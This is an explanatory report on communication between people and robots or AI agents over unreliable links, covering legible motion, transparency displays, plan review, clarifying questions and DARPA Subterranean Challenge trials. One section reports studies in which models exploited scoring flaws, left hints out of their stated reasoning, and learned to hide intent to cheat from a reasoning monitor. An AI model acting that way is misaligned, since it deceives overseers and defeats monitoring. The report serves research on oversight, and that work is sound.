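Suppose a robot faces a wall 4 metres away, with one doorway a metre to the left of straight ahead and another a metre to the right. The robot is going to the right doorway, the observer starts with no preference, and the cost function is path length in metres. Halfway along the straight path to the right doorway, the robot is 2.06 metres from it and 2.50 metres from the left one. The observer's odds in favour of the right doorway are therefore exp(0.44), or about 1.55 to 1.

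| Path to the right doorway | Length | Predictability relative to the straight path | Probability of "right" after 1 metre forward | After 2 metres forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4.12 m | 1.00 | 54% | 61% |
| Slight swing to the right | 4.24 m | 0.89 | 58% | 70% |
| Wide swing to the right | 5.06 m | 0.39 | 65% | 80% |

The slight swing adds 11 centimetres and makes the goal noticeably clearer. The wide swing makes it even clearer, but few people would expect a robot to go that way.

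Legible motion mainly helps people who are close enough to watch it live, because a delayed link can remove the benefit. At half a metre per second, the straight path takes about eight seconds. If a picture taken halfway arrives five seconds late, the robot has already gone through the doorway by the time the officer sees the picture, whether it took the straight path or the wide swing.

### What observers made of the motion

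Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people to watch videos of a dot, the robot HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it, on a scale from 1 to 7. The path designed to be predictable scored 0.8 points higher on average than the legible path, which was designed to reveal the goal early. Other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a measure that rewarded early correct answers, the legible path scored 6.75 and the predictable one 5.73 (p = 0.019). Random guessing would have scored 2.5.

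Both effects were small, each accounting for about 2% of the variation in the answers. With HERB, the supposedly predictable path matched expectations no better than the legible one. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object and got five different answers. One person thought its large hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formulas depend on the observer's idea of an efficient movement, and people have little experience to base that idea on when the machine is unfamiliar.

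A further experiment, with 297 usable responses, varied how much the dot exaggerated its path. Legibility improved as exaggeration increased to a moderate level, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident than those who saw the moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object.

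*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) went on to test legible motion in a physical task that people and a robot did together, which is harder than watching a video. The results suggest that legible motion improved performance, made the work more fluent, and made people feel more trust and comfort.

### Motion, lights and words

A robot can also announce its next move. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing so on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. Each of 210 people watched ten short videos, predicted the robot's next action from six options, and rated their confidence and trust from 1 to 7.

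With no signal, people read the agent's intention correctly about 14% of the time, roughly what guessing would give. Body language, such as leaning into a turn or crouching to give way, raised this to 44%. Accuracy was 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with a written sign. Combining matching signals did not make people more accurate than speech or text alone.

People's confidence did not match their accuracy. Those who saw no signal rated their confidence at about 4.7, even though they were nearly always wrong. Body language tripled accuracy, but confidence fell to about 4.2. Differences in trust were not significant.

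The comparison favours words, because the sign's text was "TURNING LEFT" and one of the possible answers was "Turn Left". The finding that people can read a sign better than they can interpret a lean is useful but unsurprising. Cohen and colleagues also had not optimized the movements for legibility. For the officer, the best signal is also the smallest. Choosing among six actions takes at most 2.6 bits, and the words "turning left" take about 12 at one bit per character, whereas a video of a leaning robot takes far more.

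In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) tested a robot's signals online and in a Munich science museum. The wheeled robot signalled with either a strip of coloured lights or a small humanoid robot mounted on top, which spoke, gestured and turned its head. They kept 97 online participants after excluding three who failed attention checks, and recruited another 139 at the museum.

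| Message | Understood from lights | Understood from speech and gestures |
|---|---|---|
| Request for attention | 39% | 85% |
| About to turn | 33% | 77% |
| Error | 77% | 91% |

Lights scored significantly lower than the alternative for errors (77% against 91%, p < 0.001), which contradicts Schreiter and colleagues' conclusion that lights work equally well for such simple states. The gap was smaller for errors than for the other two messages, probably because people already associate red with a fault.

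The lights also used the same red pulse for "error" and "my path is blocked", so nobody could tell from the lights alone whether to call an engineer or move a box. The officer's numeric codes would avoid this problem if each had only one meaning.

Understanding was much worse in person. On average, 65% of answers were correct online and 35% in the museum, with the largest drop for lights. Noise, distractions and poor viewing angles may have contributed. Online participants could also replay the videos, while museum visitors watched in groups of up to 30. Cohen and colleagues' figures come only from videos, so they may be too high for a robot on a real pavement.

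### Motion that suggests a different plan

A robot can also use its motion to change someone's mind. In Bo, Bejarano and colleagues' *Visual Proactivity* (2026), 30 people carried an object to one of four places, where a robot came to collect it. One version of the robot followed the person's current position, and another headed for where it predicted they would be 2.5 seconds later. A third also worked out which place was closest to itself. If the person seemed to be going elsewhere, it hinted at the closer place by steering towards a point between the two. If the hint failed, it could slow down and ask.

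Bo and colleagues grouped the third robot's trials by what happened:

- In 54%, the person started towards one place and switched to one nearer the robot without being asked.
- In 30%, the robot gave way and went to the place the person had chosen.
- In 16%, the robot stopped hinting and asked the person to choose.

One participant first thought the robot was going to the wrong place, then "realized it was guiding me by its movements". People rated this robot as influencing their decisions and contributing to the team's performance more than the other robots did.

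Trials with the third robot took an average of 8.3 seconds longer, so its influence did not save time. Bo and colleagues don't report how often people changed course with the other two robots, so some of the 54% might have switched anyway. A person who sees a robot heading somewhere unexpected can't tell from its motion whether it has a better plan or has made a mistake.

### Showing actions, reasons and expected results

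Motion can show where a robot is going but rarely why. In research on *agent transparency*, a display gives people information about an agent's plans and reasoning. The most common framework is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT. A review of experiments based on it, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes three levels:

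1. The agent's current state, goals and plans, such as "I am taking the north ramp."
2. Its reasons and constraints, such as "The south ramp is flooded."
3. What it expects to happen, including its uncertainty, such as "I should arrive in four minutes, but there is a 30% chance of rubble."

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested these levels with people directing several uncrewed vehicles (*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, 2016). An agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. In three missions out of eight, the first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. As the display added levels, people made better decisions and trusted the agent more, and their workload and response times did not increase.

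*Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army report by Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), adds that people accepted fewer bad plans and rejected fewer good ones. The officer is in a similar position when a robot recommends the east stairs. The robot can't know that the stairs may collapse, but if it gives its reasons, the officer can see that it hasn't taken this into account.

Later experiments had less consistent results. In a follow-up that showed uncertainty separately, people again made the best decisions with the fullest display, but they took longer to respond. According to the 2018 review, fuller displays increased trust in the agent's ability to analyse information, whereas Barnes and colleagues report no significant gain in trust from showing uncertainty. The two accounts may refer to different comparisons. In a third experiment, people monitored a simulated robot that carried supplies for soldiers.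 Adding the robot's predictions to the display helped people understand the robot and increased their trust in it, but adding its uncertainty did not help further.

The most useful result for a low-bandwidth link comes from an experiment with a simulated convoy. An agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes and gave no reason, a short reason such as "Dense fog ahead" (15 characters), or the same reason with the age of the information, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". When people knew little about the alternative route, the short reason made them less likely to accept bad suggestions. Adding the age cancelled this benefit, perhaps because people weren't sure how to interpret it.

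People reported more trust in the two conditions where they performed worse. Higher trust is not evidence that a display works, because people may be trusting advice they should reject. In a second RoboLeader experiment, people had information about both routes, and seeing the agent's reasons did not help in general. Reviews that pool transparency experiments also disagree about whether transparency improves performance on average.

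*Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) points out that the SAT studies tested static decisions in which nothing carried over from one trial to the next. In the car park, a reason can go out of date while the officer is reading it. If a robot's report that the ramp is clear takes ten seconds to arrive, the officer needs to know when the robot looked. The age of information confused people in the convoy, but it could be essential here, so a team should agree beforehand how to state it.

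### Plans and progress reports in ordinary language

The agents in the SAT studies had displays designed for one task. An agent built on a language model can describe almost any task in ordinary sentences, but it can also attempt far more tasks, so people have more to find out about it. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve questions that people and agents have to settle.

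| Direction | Questions |
|---|---|
| From the agent to the person | What can the agent do? What is it about to do? What is it doing now? Did it cause side effects? Did it achieve the goal? |
| From the person to the agent | What should the agent achieve? Which preferences should it respect? What should it do differently next time? |
| Both | How can the person check the agent's behaviour? How can the agent seem consistent? How much detail should it give? Which past exchanges should it take into account? |

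SAT covers much of what the agent should report while it works, and the catalogue adds what a person needs to know before and after. Suppose an agent fixes a software bug but removes an unrelated feature. If it reports only "bug fixed", that is true but omits the removed feature, which the person may not think to ask about.

Consistency is harder to achieve with language models because their output partly depends on chance. An agent asked twice for the same chart may use real data the first time and generate data from memory the second. The charts could look alike, so the person would have no reason to check the source.

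Bansal and colleagues drew their list from earlier research and their own experience of building agents. The list doesn't measure how common or harmful each problem is. It also contains a conflict between giving people enough detail to check an agent and keeping messages quick to send and read, which a weak communication link makes worse. PACT cut messages between agents to an action, its evidence and a result, and this format could be one compromise for reports to people.

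### Reviewing a plan before the agent acts

A written plan lets people object before the agent acts. It also reduces waiting when communication is delayed. If messages take six seconds each way, approving a ten-step plan once adds 12 seconds, while approving each step separately adds two minutes.

In 2025, Gaole He and colleagues tested human involvement in planning and execution with 248 people and a language-model agent that did simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Depending on their group, people could edit the plan, take part in carrying it out, do both or do neither. The arrangement worked well when the plan was good and people took part in carrying it out where necessary. But people found it hard to judge how far to trust a plan that merely looked plausible.

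This is a problem for the officer, because a weak communication link makes it easier to approve a plan beforehand than to supervise each step. A plan also can't show how the agent will respond to events the plan doesn't mention. The officer can reduce the problem by reviewing conditions as well as steps, for example by asking the robot to add "if the ramp is wet, stop and report".

Editing a plan may give people more control than accepting or rejecting it. K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues built Cocoa, a system in which a researcher and an agent write a plan together in a shared document and divide its steps between them. In a laboratory study with 16 people, participants found it easier to steer the agent with Cocoa than through an ordinary chat, and Cocoa was no harder to use. The study was small, and people who feel in control may still miss bad steps. Measuring how often people reject plans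 in their own work would require usage records.

### Whether the stated reasons are true

When people approve a plan because of the reasons an agent gives, they assume those reasons are why the agent chose it. They can check the plan against what the agent then does, but the reasons are harder to check because the same action could have had several causes. If a robot says it avoided the stairs because of a crack, watching it drive away from them doesn't show whether the crack affected its choice.

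Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured faithfulness by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note saying which answer an expert favoured. They selected cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint, then checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

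They also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring let them earn points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most of these settings they mentioned it in their reasoning in fewer than 2%. An officer who read such reasoning would see an argument for the chosen answer but no mention of the flaw that had prompted it.

Other researchers replied that the hints were too easy to be a fair test, because a model can copy a suggested answer without needing to write out any reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, repeated the test in 2025 with hints that took several steps to use, and models nearly always wrote out the steps. The same year, a team at Google DeepMind led by Scott Emmons found that when a task required written reasoning, models struggled to hide their purpose from a monitor without substantial help.

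These results are compatible because written reasoning can leave out a simple influence on an answer and still reveal a complicated plan. It is better evidence of a robot's plan for a long task, such as crossing four rooms, than of its reason for a simple choice, such as preferring the left door.

Even incomplete reasoning can therefore be useful to a monitor. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one language model to monitor another for cheating on coding problems. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalized the coding model for writing down its intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing the intention down. Developers who train a model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning may lose the evidence they wanted to monitor.

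All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. The rates varied with the model and the task, so they are not a reliable estimate for a current agent. The method also requires readable text, which agents that exchange hidden states don't produce.

The officer's radio would rarely have enough bandwidth for the full reasoning. A robot could send a summary, but that adds another step that might leave out the real cause. An onboard monitor could instead read all the reasoning and transmit only a warning when it found something suspicious. This would take very little bandwidth, but the officer would have to trust the monitor too.

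## Experiments on how AI agents read people's intentions

Agents can find people's intentions just as hard to read, because people rarely say everything they mean. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone at a desk who tells a robot, "It's dark in here." In the evening, the person probably wants the robot to turn on the lamp, but in the early morning they may want it to open the curtains.

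Short instructions are ambiguous because speakers leave out whatever they expect the listener to know. An agent that lacks that knowledge can infer the goal from the situation and the person's actions, ask the person, or act on its best guess and let the person correct it. The maze agent in Gnomes at Night used its nine flags to infer what people wanted.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the officer tells a robot near the north ramp to "check the ramp", and the robot at first considers the north and south ramps equally likely. It estimates that the officer would say just "the ramp" 60% of the time when meaning the north ramp, but only 30% of the time when meaning the south ramp. Using Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies the even starting odds by the ratio of these figures, which gives odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% chance that the officer means the north ramp.

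The robot then sees the officer's floodlight swing north. It estimates that this would happen 80% of the time if the officer meant the north ramp and 20% otherwise. The odds that the officer meant the north ramp rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%.

Let *p* be the robot's confidence in its best guess, *L* the time lost by acting on a wrong guess, and *q* the time a question and its answer take. Asking is better than guessing silently when *q* is less than (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as *p* being below 1 − *q*/*L*. If searching the wrong ramp wastes six minutes and an exchange takes 30 seconds, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 92% sure. If the exchange takes a minute, the threshold falls to 83%, and the robot no longer needs to ask once it has seen the floodlight.

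The robot could also announce "going to north ramp" and set off at once. If it is wrong, the officer's objection arrives after 30 seconds and the robot takes another 30 to come back, so it loses one minute instead of six.

| What the robot has to go on | Chance of north | Average loss if it guesses silently | If it asks | If it announces and goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | 67% | 120 seconds | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
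| The instruction and the floodlight | 89% | 40 seconds | 30 seconds | 7 seconds |

Announcing works best here because the mistake is easy to undo. It would be a poor choice before the robot drives onto the east stairs, where a mistake would be harder to undo. The wording also matters, because "going to the ramp" would not tell the officer which ramp the robot had chosen.

The calculation depends on accurate estimates by the robot. If the floodlight follows the ambulance crew and swings north half the time whatever the officer wants, its movement is no evidence of the officer's intention, and the true chance is still 67%. A robot that puts the chance at 89% would skip a one-minute question that would have saved the team a net minute on average.

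Questions also become less useful as work proceeds. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, withheld information from agents and supplied it at a fixed point in the task. On tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents had a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts if they never learned the goal, and an 80% chance if they knew it from the start. The chance was 78% when they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths.

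Missing inputs, such as which data source to use, could be supplied later. The success rate was 46% when this information arrived a tenth of the way through and 36% when it arrived halfway through, compared with 33% without it. Some of the groups were very small, but the pattern suggests the officer should settle each robot's destination first if the link is likely to get worse.

### Confirming before acting

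Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues tested what people think of a robot that confirms its understanding. In their laboratory, 32 people worked with Tiago, a wheeled robot with an arm, on two tasks: stocking a grocery shelf, and preparing a pretend injection for a critically ill patient while a ten-minute timer counted down. A second robot gave Tiago scripted indirect requests so every participant saw how Tiago handled them.

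For half the participants, the Tiago robot asked for confirmation before acting and described objects precisely. For the other half, it acted without asking and repeated the person's own words for objects. Within each half, it understood eight people correctly and misread the other eight in plausible ways.

Confirmation and precise wording always went together, so the study can't separate their effects. It also can't show whether confirmation makes a team more successful, because the researchers decided beforehand whether Tiago would understand. They measured how people felt about the communication instead.

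People's sense of mutual understanding depended on whether Tiago understood them (p < 0.001), but confirmation had no clear effect on it (p = 0.096). People reported making more effort themselves when Tiago misunderstood them (p = 0.016) and when it asked for confirmation (p < 0.001). The effect of confirmation on effort is less certain than its p-value suggests, because four different effects in the analysis have the same tiny standard error of 0.002. This is implausible with 32 people and may mean that the statistical model did not fit properly. People also thought Tiago was making more effort when it asked them to confirm a wrong interpretation (p = 0.021), though Zhang and colleagues treat this as only suggestive.

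The interviews help explain why people reacted as they did. During the grocery task, people found it tiring to confirm things that Tiago had already understood, and one "just wanted to press a skip button". They welcomed the same questions when preparing the injection. Six people said the difference in stakes did not affect them because they knew it was a simulation, so a real emergency might have a stronger effect.

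When Tiago misunderstood and acted without asking, people had to notice the mistake and rephrase the request. One participant began checking that Tiago knew which box held 30 grams of powder before asking for it, which meant that the person, rather than the robot, had to start the clarifying exchange.

### Building a shared shorthand

Partners who work together for a while need fewer words, because they develop names for things they have already discussed. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens between people and GPT-5.2, a model that can process text and images. A director saw 12 baskets in a particular order and described them so that a matcher could put them in the same order. The baskets had no obvious names, and the matcher had a few extra baskets to rule out. The partners could type as many messages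 as they liked.

Each of the 89 pairs played four rounds with the same baskets in a new order, and the partners kept their roles throughout.

| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round one | Average change per round | Words used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points | Fewest, falling by 75 per round |
| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points | About three times as many at first, with no significant fall |
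| GPT-5.2 directing a person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points | About twice as many at first, with no significant fall |
| A person directing GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | No significant change | Most, with no significant fall |

By the third round, one pair of people had settled on "scary rodent" for a basket they had earlier needed several attempts to describe. Over half the content words in people's descriptions came from the previous round. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, this overlap dropped sharply in the last two rounds because the model kept adding new details. It also sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which explains part of the fall in accuracy.

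As the matcher, GPT-5.2 often repeated a description in full and asked for confirmation, while people typically wrote "done" or "got it". One person picked up the detail about feet from GPT-5.2's questions and called a basket "the front facing rabbit with feet", but GPT-5.2 replied by adding the rabbit's red eyes again. People rated their human partners' capability at 4.7 to 4.8 out of 5 and GPT-5.2's at 2.6 to 2.8.

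The main experiment ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off so that it would reply quickly. In follow-up games between two copies with reasoning turned on, accuracy in the last round was 92% to 100%, compared with 77% in the main experiment. Zeng and colleagues still see no sign of common ground, because accuracy did not rise steadily and messages stayed long. But each setting had at most two games, and the lack of reasoning may partly explain the steep decline. The researchers did not test a reasoning model with people, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2.

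They also describe an experiment by Cameron Jones and colleagues, which suggests that the difficulty comes from pairing people with models. Over 50 rounds of a similar game, pairs of people and pairs of models both became more accurate and more consistent in their wording. Mixed pairs did poorly, even when a prompt told the model to be concise and write more like a person. These partners could not converse, so they could not ask what a description meant.

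Shorthand saves the most time on a low-bandwidth link. "The crushed silver van between the second and third pillars on the left" has 71 characters, or about 71 bits at one bit per character. At 5 bits per second, it takes 14 seconds to send, while "silver van" takes 2. If the robot repeats the full description to confirm it, the exchange takes twice as long. If the robot then describes the van in different words, the officer may think it has found another vehicle. The team can agree on names for ramps and stairs before the robots go in, but not for things the robots have yet to find.

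### How often agents ask

Language-model agents often guess when instructions are incomplete. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), human annotators thought that at least 96% of a sample of vague requests called for a clarifying question. The model Qwen3.5-27B asked for clarification about 2% of the time unless prompted to ask.

The software around a model can also affect how often the model asks questions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four *harnesses*, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked questions in 9% to 11% of runs in three of the harnesses and 27% in the fourth. Nobody answered the questions, so the researchers estimated the effect of answers by assigning each run with a question the average result for the same model and harness with full instructions.

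| What the instructions left out | Finished the task | Finished it within the rules | Estimate if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | Not applicable |
| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The rules | 77.5% | 0% | 3.2% |

Agents finished just as many tasks when the rules were missing, but broke a rule every time. They seldom asked, probably because nothing in their instructions showed that a rule was missing. The officer should therefore first send the prohibition on the east stairs.

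Newer models ask more questions, at least on easy tasks. When Gulati and colleagues let agents ask freely, GPT-5.2 did so in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *EA-Bench* (Xu, Wan and Zhao, 2026) compared nine later models on office tasks with three increasing levels of missing information. OpenAI's Astra requested an average of 1.0, 2.1 and 3.1 facts at these levels, while the company's older GPT-5.5 requested 0.3, 1.0 and 1.6. On hard tasks, however, Astra requested almost nothing and the other eight models requested nothing. Measuring how often agents ask in people's everyday work would require usage records.

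### Whether the questions help

Answers to an agent's questions can make a large difference. In Li, Wang and colleagues' *SWE-Clar* (2026), agents built software for 100 tasks based on paid freelance jobs. They could question a simulated client before they started work but not during it, much like robots that will soon lose contact.

| Model | Tasks passed without asking | After asking | With full requirements from the start |
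|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that asked questions, passing 67% of the tasks. The instructions told agents to clarify important details, so these results show how well agents can do when they ask. Even after the client had fully explained a requirement missing from the original request, agents described it wrongly 3% to 6% of the time.

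Agents can ask unnecessary questions. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), an agent turned written briefs into engineering design problems. When allowed to ask, it asked 14 questions about the seven briefs that needed clarification and 45 about briefs that were already complete. Training can improve an agent's judgment about when to ask. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 86% of vague instructions, and on a test that also included complete instructions, it correctly chose whether to ask 84% of the time. A model in *Asking What Matters* (2026) learned to match GPT-5's success on software tasks with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

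The simulated people in tests like these usually know the answers and reply immediately. When messages are delayed, an agent can save time by combining its questions in one message, just as the officer can save time by approving a whole plan at once. This works only if none of the questions depends on the answer to another.

Questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to judge an assistant's plans for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. The plans matched those answers, but two-thirds broke one requirement in the person's brief.

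| | Without questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People were more satisfied after answering questions, but they accepted more of both sound and faulty plans and became no better at telling them apart. They accepted 60% of faulty plans when the mistake concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else. An officer who has just told a robot which ramp to search may likewise pay less attention to whether it searched the right level.

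### Why better guessing does not remove the need to ask

Agents that are better at inferring what people want need to ask fewer questions. In the ramp example, seeing the floodlight cut the average time lost by guessing without asking from two minutes to 40 seconds. But agents still sometimes need to ask, because they can't infer a fact that appears nowhere in what they have seen or heard, such as the officer's knowledge that the stairs may fall.

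A confident wrong guess also gives the person no sign that the agent needs correcting. The robot sets off for the wrong ramp as promptly as it would for the right one, and the officer may not find out until it reports an empty ramp six minutes later. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) identifies this as one of three common failure patterns, in which an agent holds a wrong belief and never detects that anything is missing. A rule to ask when unsure would not help in these cases.

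Test scores can hide the problem because a lucky guess counts as a success. *EgoUseBench* (2026) examined 78 successful runs in which agents had to work out which item on a website a person wanted. In 69 of them, the agent chose while at least two items still fitted the request. Xu and colleagues found that 22.7% of successes on easy tasks with imperfect instructions lacked the necessary evidence. A person who sees only the results could easily conclude that such an agent understands what they want, and check its next choice less carefully.

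An agent can state how it has interpreted an instruction without waiting for an answer. The words "north ramp" take about 10 bits, which even the officer's radio can carry in a few seconds. The officer can then object if the robot has chosen the wrong ramp, provided the message arrives and the officer has time to read it.

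## Field trials of robots with unreliable links to their operators

Outside the laboratory, a message may never arrive, or may arrive while the person who needs it is busy with another robot. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested teams on both problems in the Subterranean Challenge, a three-year, $82 million competition. Teams sent robots into a mine, a never-used nuclear power plant, and finally a course inside a cavern in Kentucky, where the robots had no satellite positioning and poor radio reception.

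*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues) describes the rules of the final in September 2021. Only one member of each team, the human supervisor, could manage the robots during the 60-minute run. The robots searched for 40 objects, including mobile phones and mannequins that represented survivors. A team scored a point for each report that named the right type of object and placed it within 5 metres of its true position, so it earned nothing for an object that a robot found but couldn't report.

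### Working through gaps in the link

At an earlier round, one team had only four months to prepare and gave its robots very little autonomy. *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes how the supervisor drove a robot by video until the link could no longer carry the video, then backed the robot up a little and left it there as a radio relay. The next robot could then go further, but only one robot could move at a time.

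Team CSIRO Data61, led by Australia's national science agency, gave its robots work they could continue without contact. In *Multi-modal User Interface for Multi-robot Control in Underground Environments*, Chen, O'Brien and colleagues describe how the team's supervisor could send a robot a list of commands, but the robots normally divided tasks by auction. Each robot bid on tasks such as exploring a tunnel, basing its bid on the effort involved, the expected reward and any earlier failures. All the robots in contact with each other applied the same rules to pick the winner, which added the task to its queue.

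The supervisor could steer the auctions by marking a region as high or low priority. Robots did high-priority tasks before all others, and a low priority kept them away from dangerous places. These regions worked much like the policies that Klein and his colleagues had recommended.

When the link broke, each group of robots that could still communicate with each other kept holding auctions, so the work could continue. Two groups might assign the same tunnel to different robots, which could waste some effort, but when the groups met again, the robot with the lower bid gave the tunnel up.

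The supervisor also set how long a robot could stay out of contact before it had to come back and share its data. A short limit kept the supervisor better informed but left less time for searching. If a robot is ten minutes beyond the last relay, each round trip takes twenty minutes, a third of an hour-long run. Robots from the University of Colorado's Team MARBLE instead returned once they had three unreported finds, or after five minutes of exploring with at least one.

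CSIRO Data61's robots also shared maps. Each robot made a new piece of map every five seconds, exchanged pieces with any robot it met, and assembled the whole map for itself. If the link failed, the software discarded live video, since an old picture is of little use for steering, but stored map pieces and finds until it could deliver them. In the final, a legged robot fell over, and another robot passing nearby received its data and later sent it to the base. This gave the team its last point in the final seconds of the run.

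The robots also had to make some physical decisions alone. CSIRO Data61's legged robots climbed and descended stairs while out of contact. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) reports that a brief power cut left another team's supervisor with only half the display and no contact with most of the robots. The robots and their network kept working because they ran mainly on batteries. An officer's robots would also need to keep working through such a failure, because the equipment at the entrance can fail as easily as the radio inside.

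### Sixteen missions with and without an operator

The competition couldn't show how much the supervisors contributed, because no team repeated its run without a supervisor. Robinson, Williams and colleagues at CSIRO Data61 and Monash University later studied this question in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), which reports 16 missions lasting ten hours in total. Four were earlier hour-long cave runs, all with an operator, so only the other 12 allow a comparison.

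Those 12 missions lasted 30 minutes each and took place over three days at a test site in Brisbane. The researchers rearranged the course each day and hid 16 objects in it. Two expert operators, who had each taken part in about 100 earlier runs, worked with three or four robots. Each operator first ran a mission with full control, then watched the robots search the same course on their own. In both conditions, the operator checked the robots' finds before submitting them.

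| Six missions of each kind | With the operator's input | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Average time to the first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average wait before the operator looked at a detection | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average further wait before the operator submitted it | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
| Emergency stops for safety | 2 | 3 |

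The operators helped the robots find nine more objects. In two of the six pairs of missions, however, both teams found the same number, and in one of these the autonomous robots finished four minutes sooner. Much of the operators' value seems to have come from getting the robots past particular obstacles. In one pair, the autonomous robots failed to get past a narrow gap that the operator had steered them through.

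Operators took longer to handle finds when they were also directing robots. The order of the missions may explain part of this difference, since the operator had already searched the same course before every autonomous run and probably recognized many of the objects. Robinson and colleagues also report a 34% lower rate of safety stops with an operator, but this is based on only two stops with an operator and three without.

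The operators' impressions did not match these measurements. They rated their performance about the same in both conditions, although they reported more mental effort when they had control. One described his involvement as "very minimal", but according to the logs, robots with an operator spent 70% of the mission in a mode directed by the operator and 12% in full autonomy. Both could be true, because a priority region takes seconds to draw and can guide a robot for many minutes. Operators drove robots by hand for about two minutes per mission on average.

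After watching the autonomous missions, the operators said they trusted the robots more and would intervene less. Intervening less may be right for an easy course. One operator recalled an earlier cave run in which operators took control because they lacked confidence in the robots, and rolled them over. But the scores don't support leaving the robots alone in general, since operators who felt they had contributed little still helped to find more objects.

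The study also provides little evidence about poor communication. The robots' software couldn't decide where to place radio relays, so the researchers placed the relays beforehand. The operators' advantage of nine objects was therefore measured over a reasonably good link, and it could be smaller if their commands arrived late or not at all.

### Fourteen minutes that mattered

Team MARBLE's final run suggests that an operator can matter much more on a difficult course. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team came third with 18 points, behind two teams with 23. The team's four robots explored by themselves for most of the hour, but the supervisor took over five times after launching them.

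Two of these interventions together took 14 of the 60 minutes and led to eight of the 18 points. The supervisor spent four minutes driving a legged robot through a narrow cave passage and ten minutes guiding another through thick fog. The paper's table attributes six of the eight points to the cave and two to the fog, but its text reverses these figures.

Biggie and Heckman, in *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems*, explain why the robots would not have made these choices. The robots' software avoided the passage because a robot was more likely to get stuck or fall there. The supervisor accepted that risk after looking at the layout of the cave, and guessed that there was more to explore beyond the fog. In both cases, the supervisor had a better idea of which risks the mission justified.

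The other three interventions earned no points. Two were short precautions to keep robots from leaving the course. In the third, the supervisor tried for more than three minutes to drive a robot down some stairs but failed because the connection kept dropping. Steering by hand needs a link that works throughout the manoeuvre, whereas a command to explore a region has to get through only once.

The two studies are compatible. In both, the robots handled most of the work, and the operator helped most at a few places where the robots got stuck or held back. MARBLE's course had at least two such places with a lot to find beyond them. The average benefit of an operator at one site is therefore a poor predictor of the benefit at another.

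MARBLE's supervisor could do this only because the link was better than the team had expected. The team noticed spare capacity at the final and added compressed pictures from the legged robots at about one per second. These made up 51.6 of the 125.2 megabytes that crossed the network during the run. The supervisor used them to steer through the fog and to find five objects that the robots' detection software had missed. The extra bandwidth let the supervisor contribute more, although the robots didn't need it to keep exploring.

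### Mars rovers

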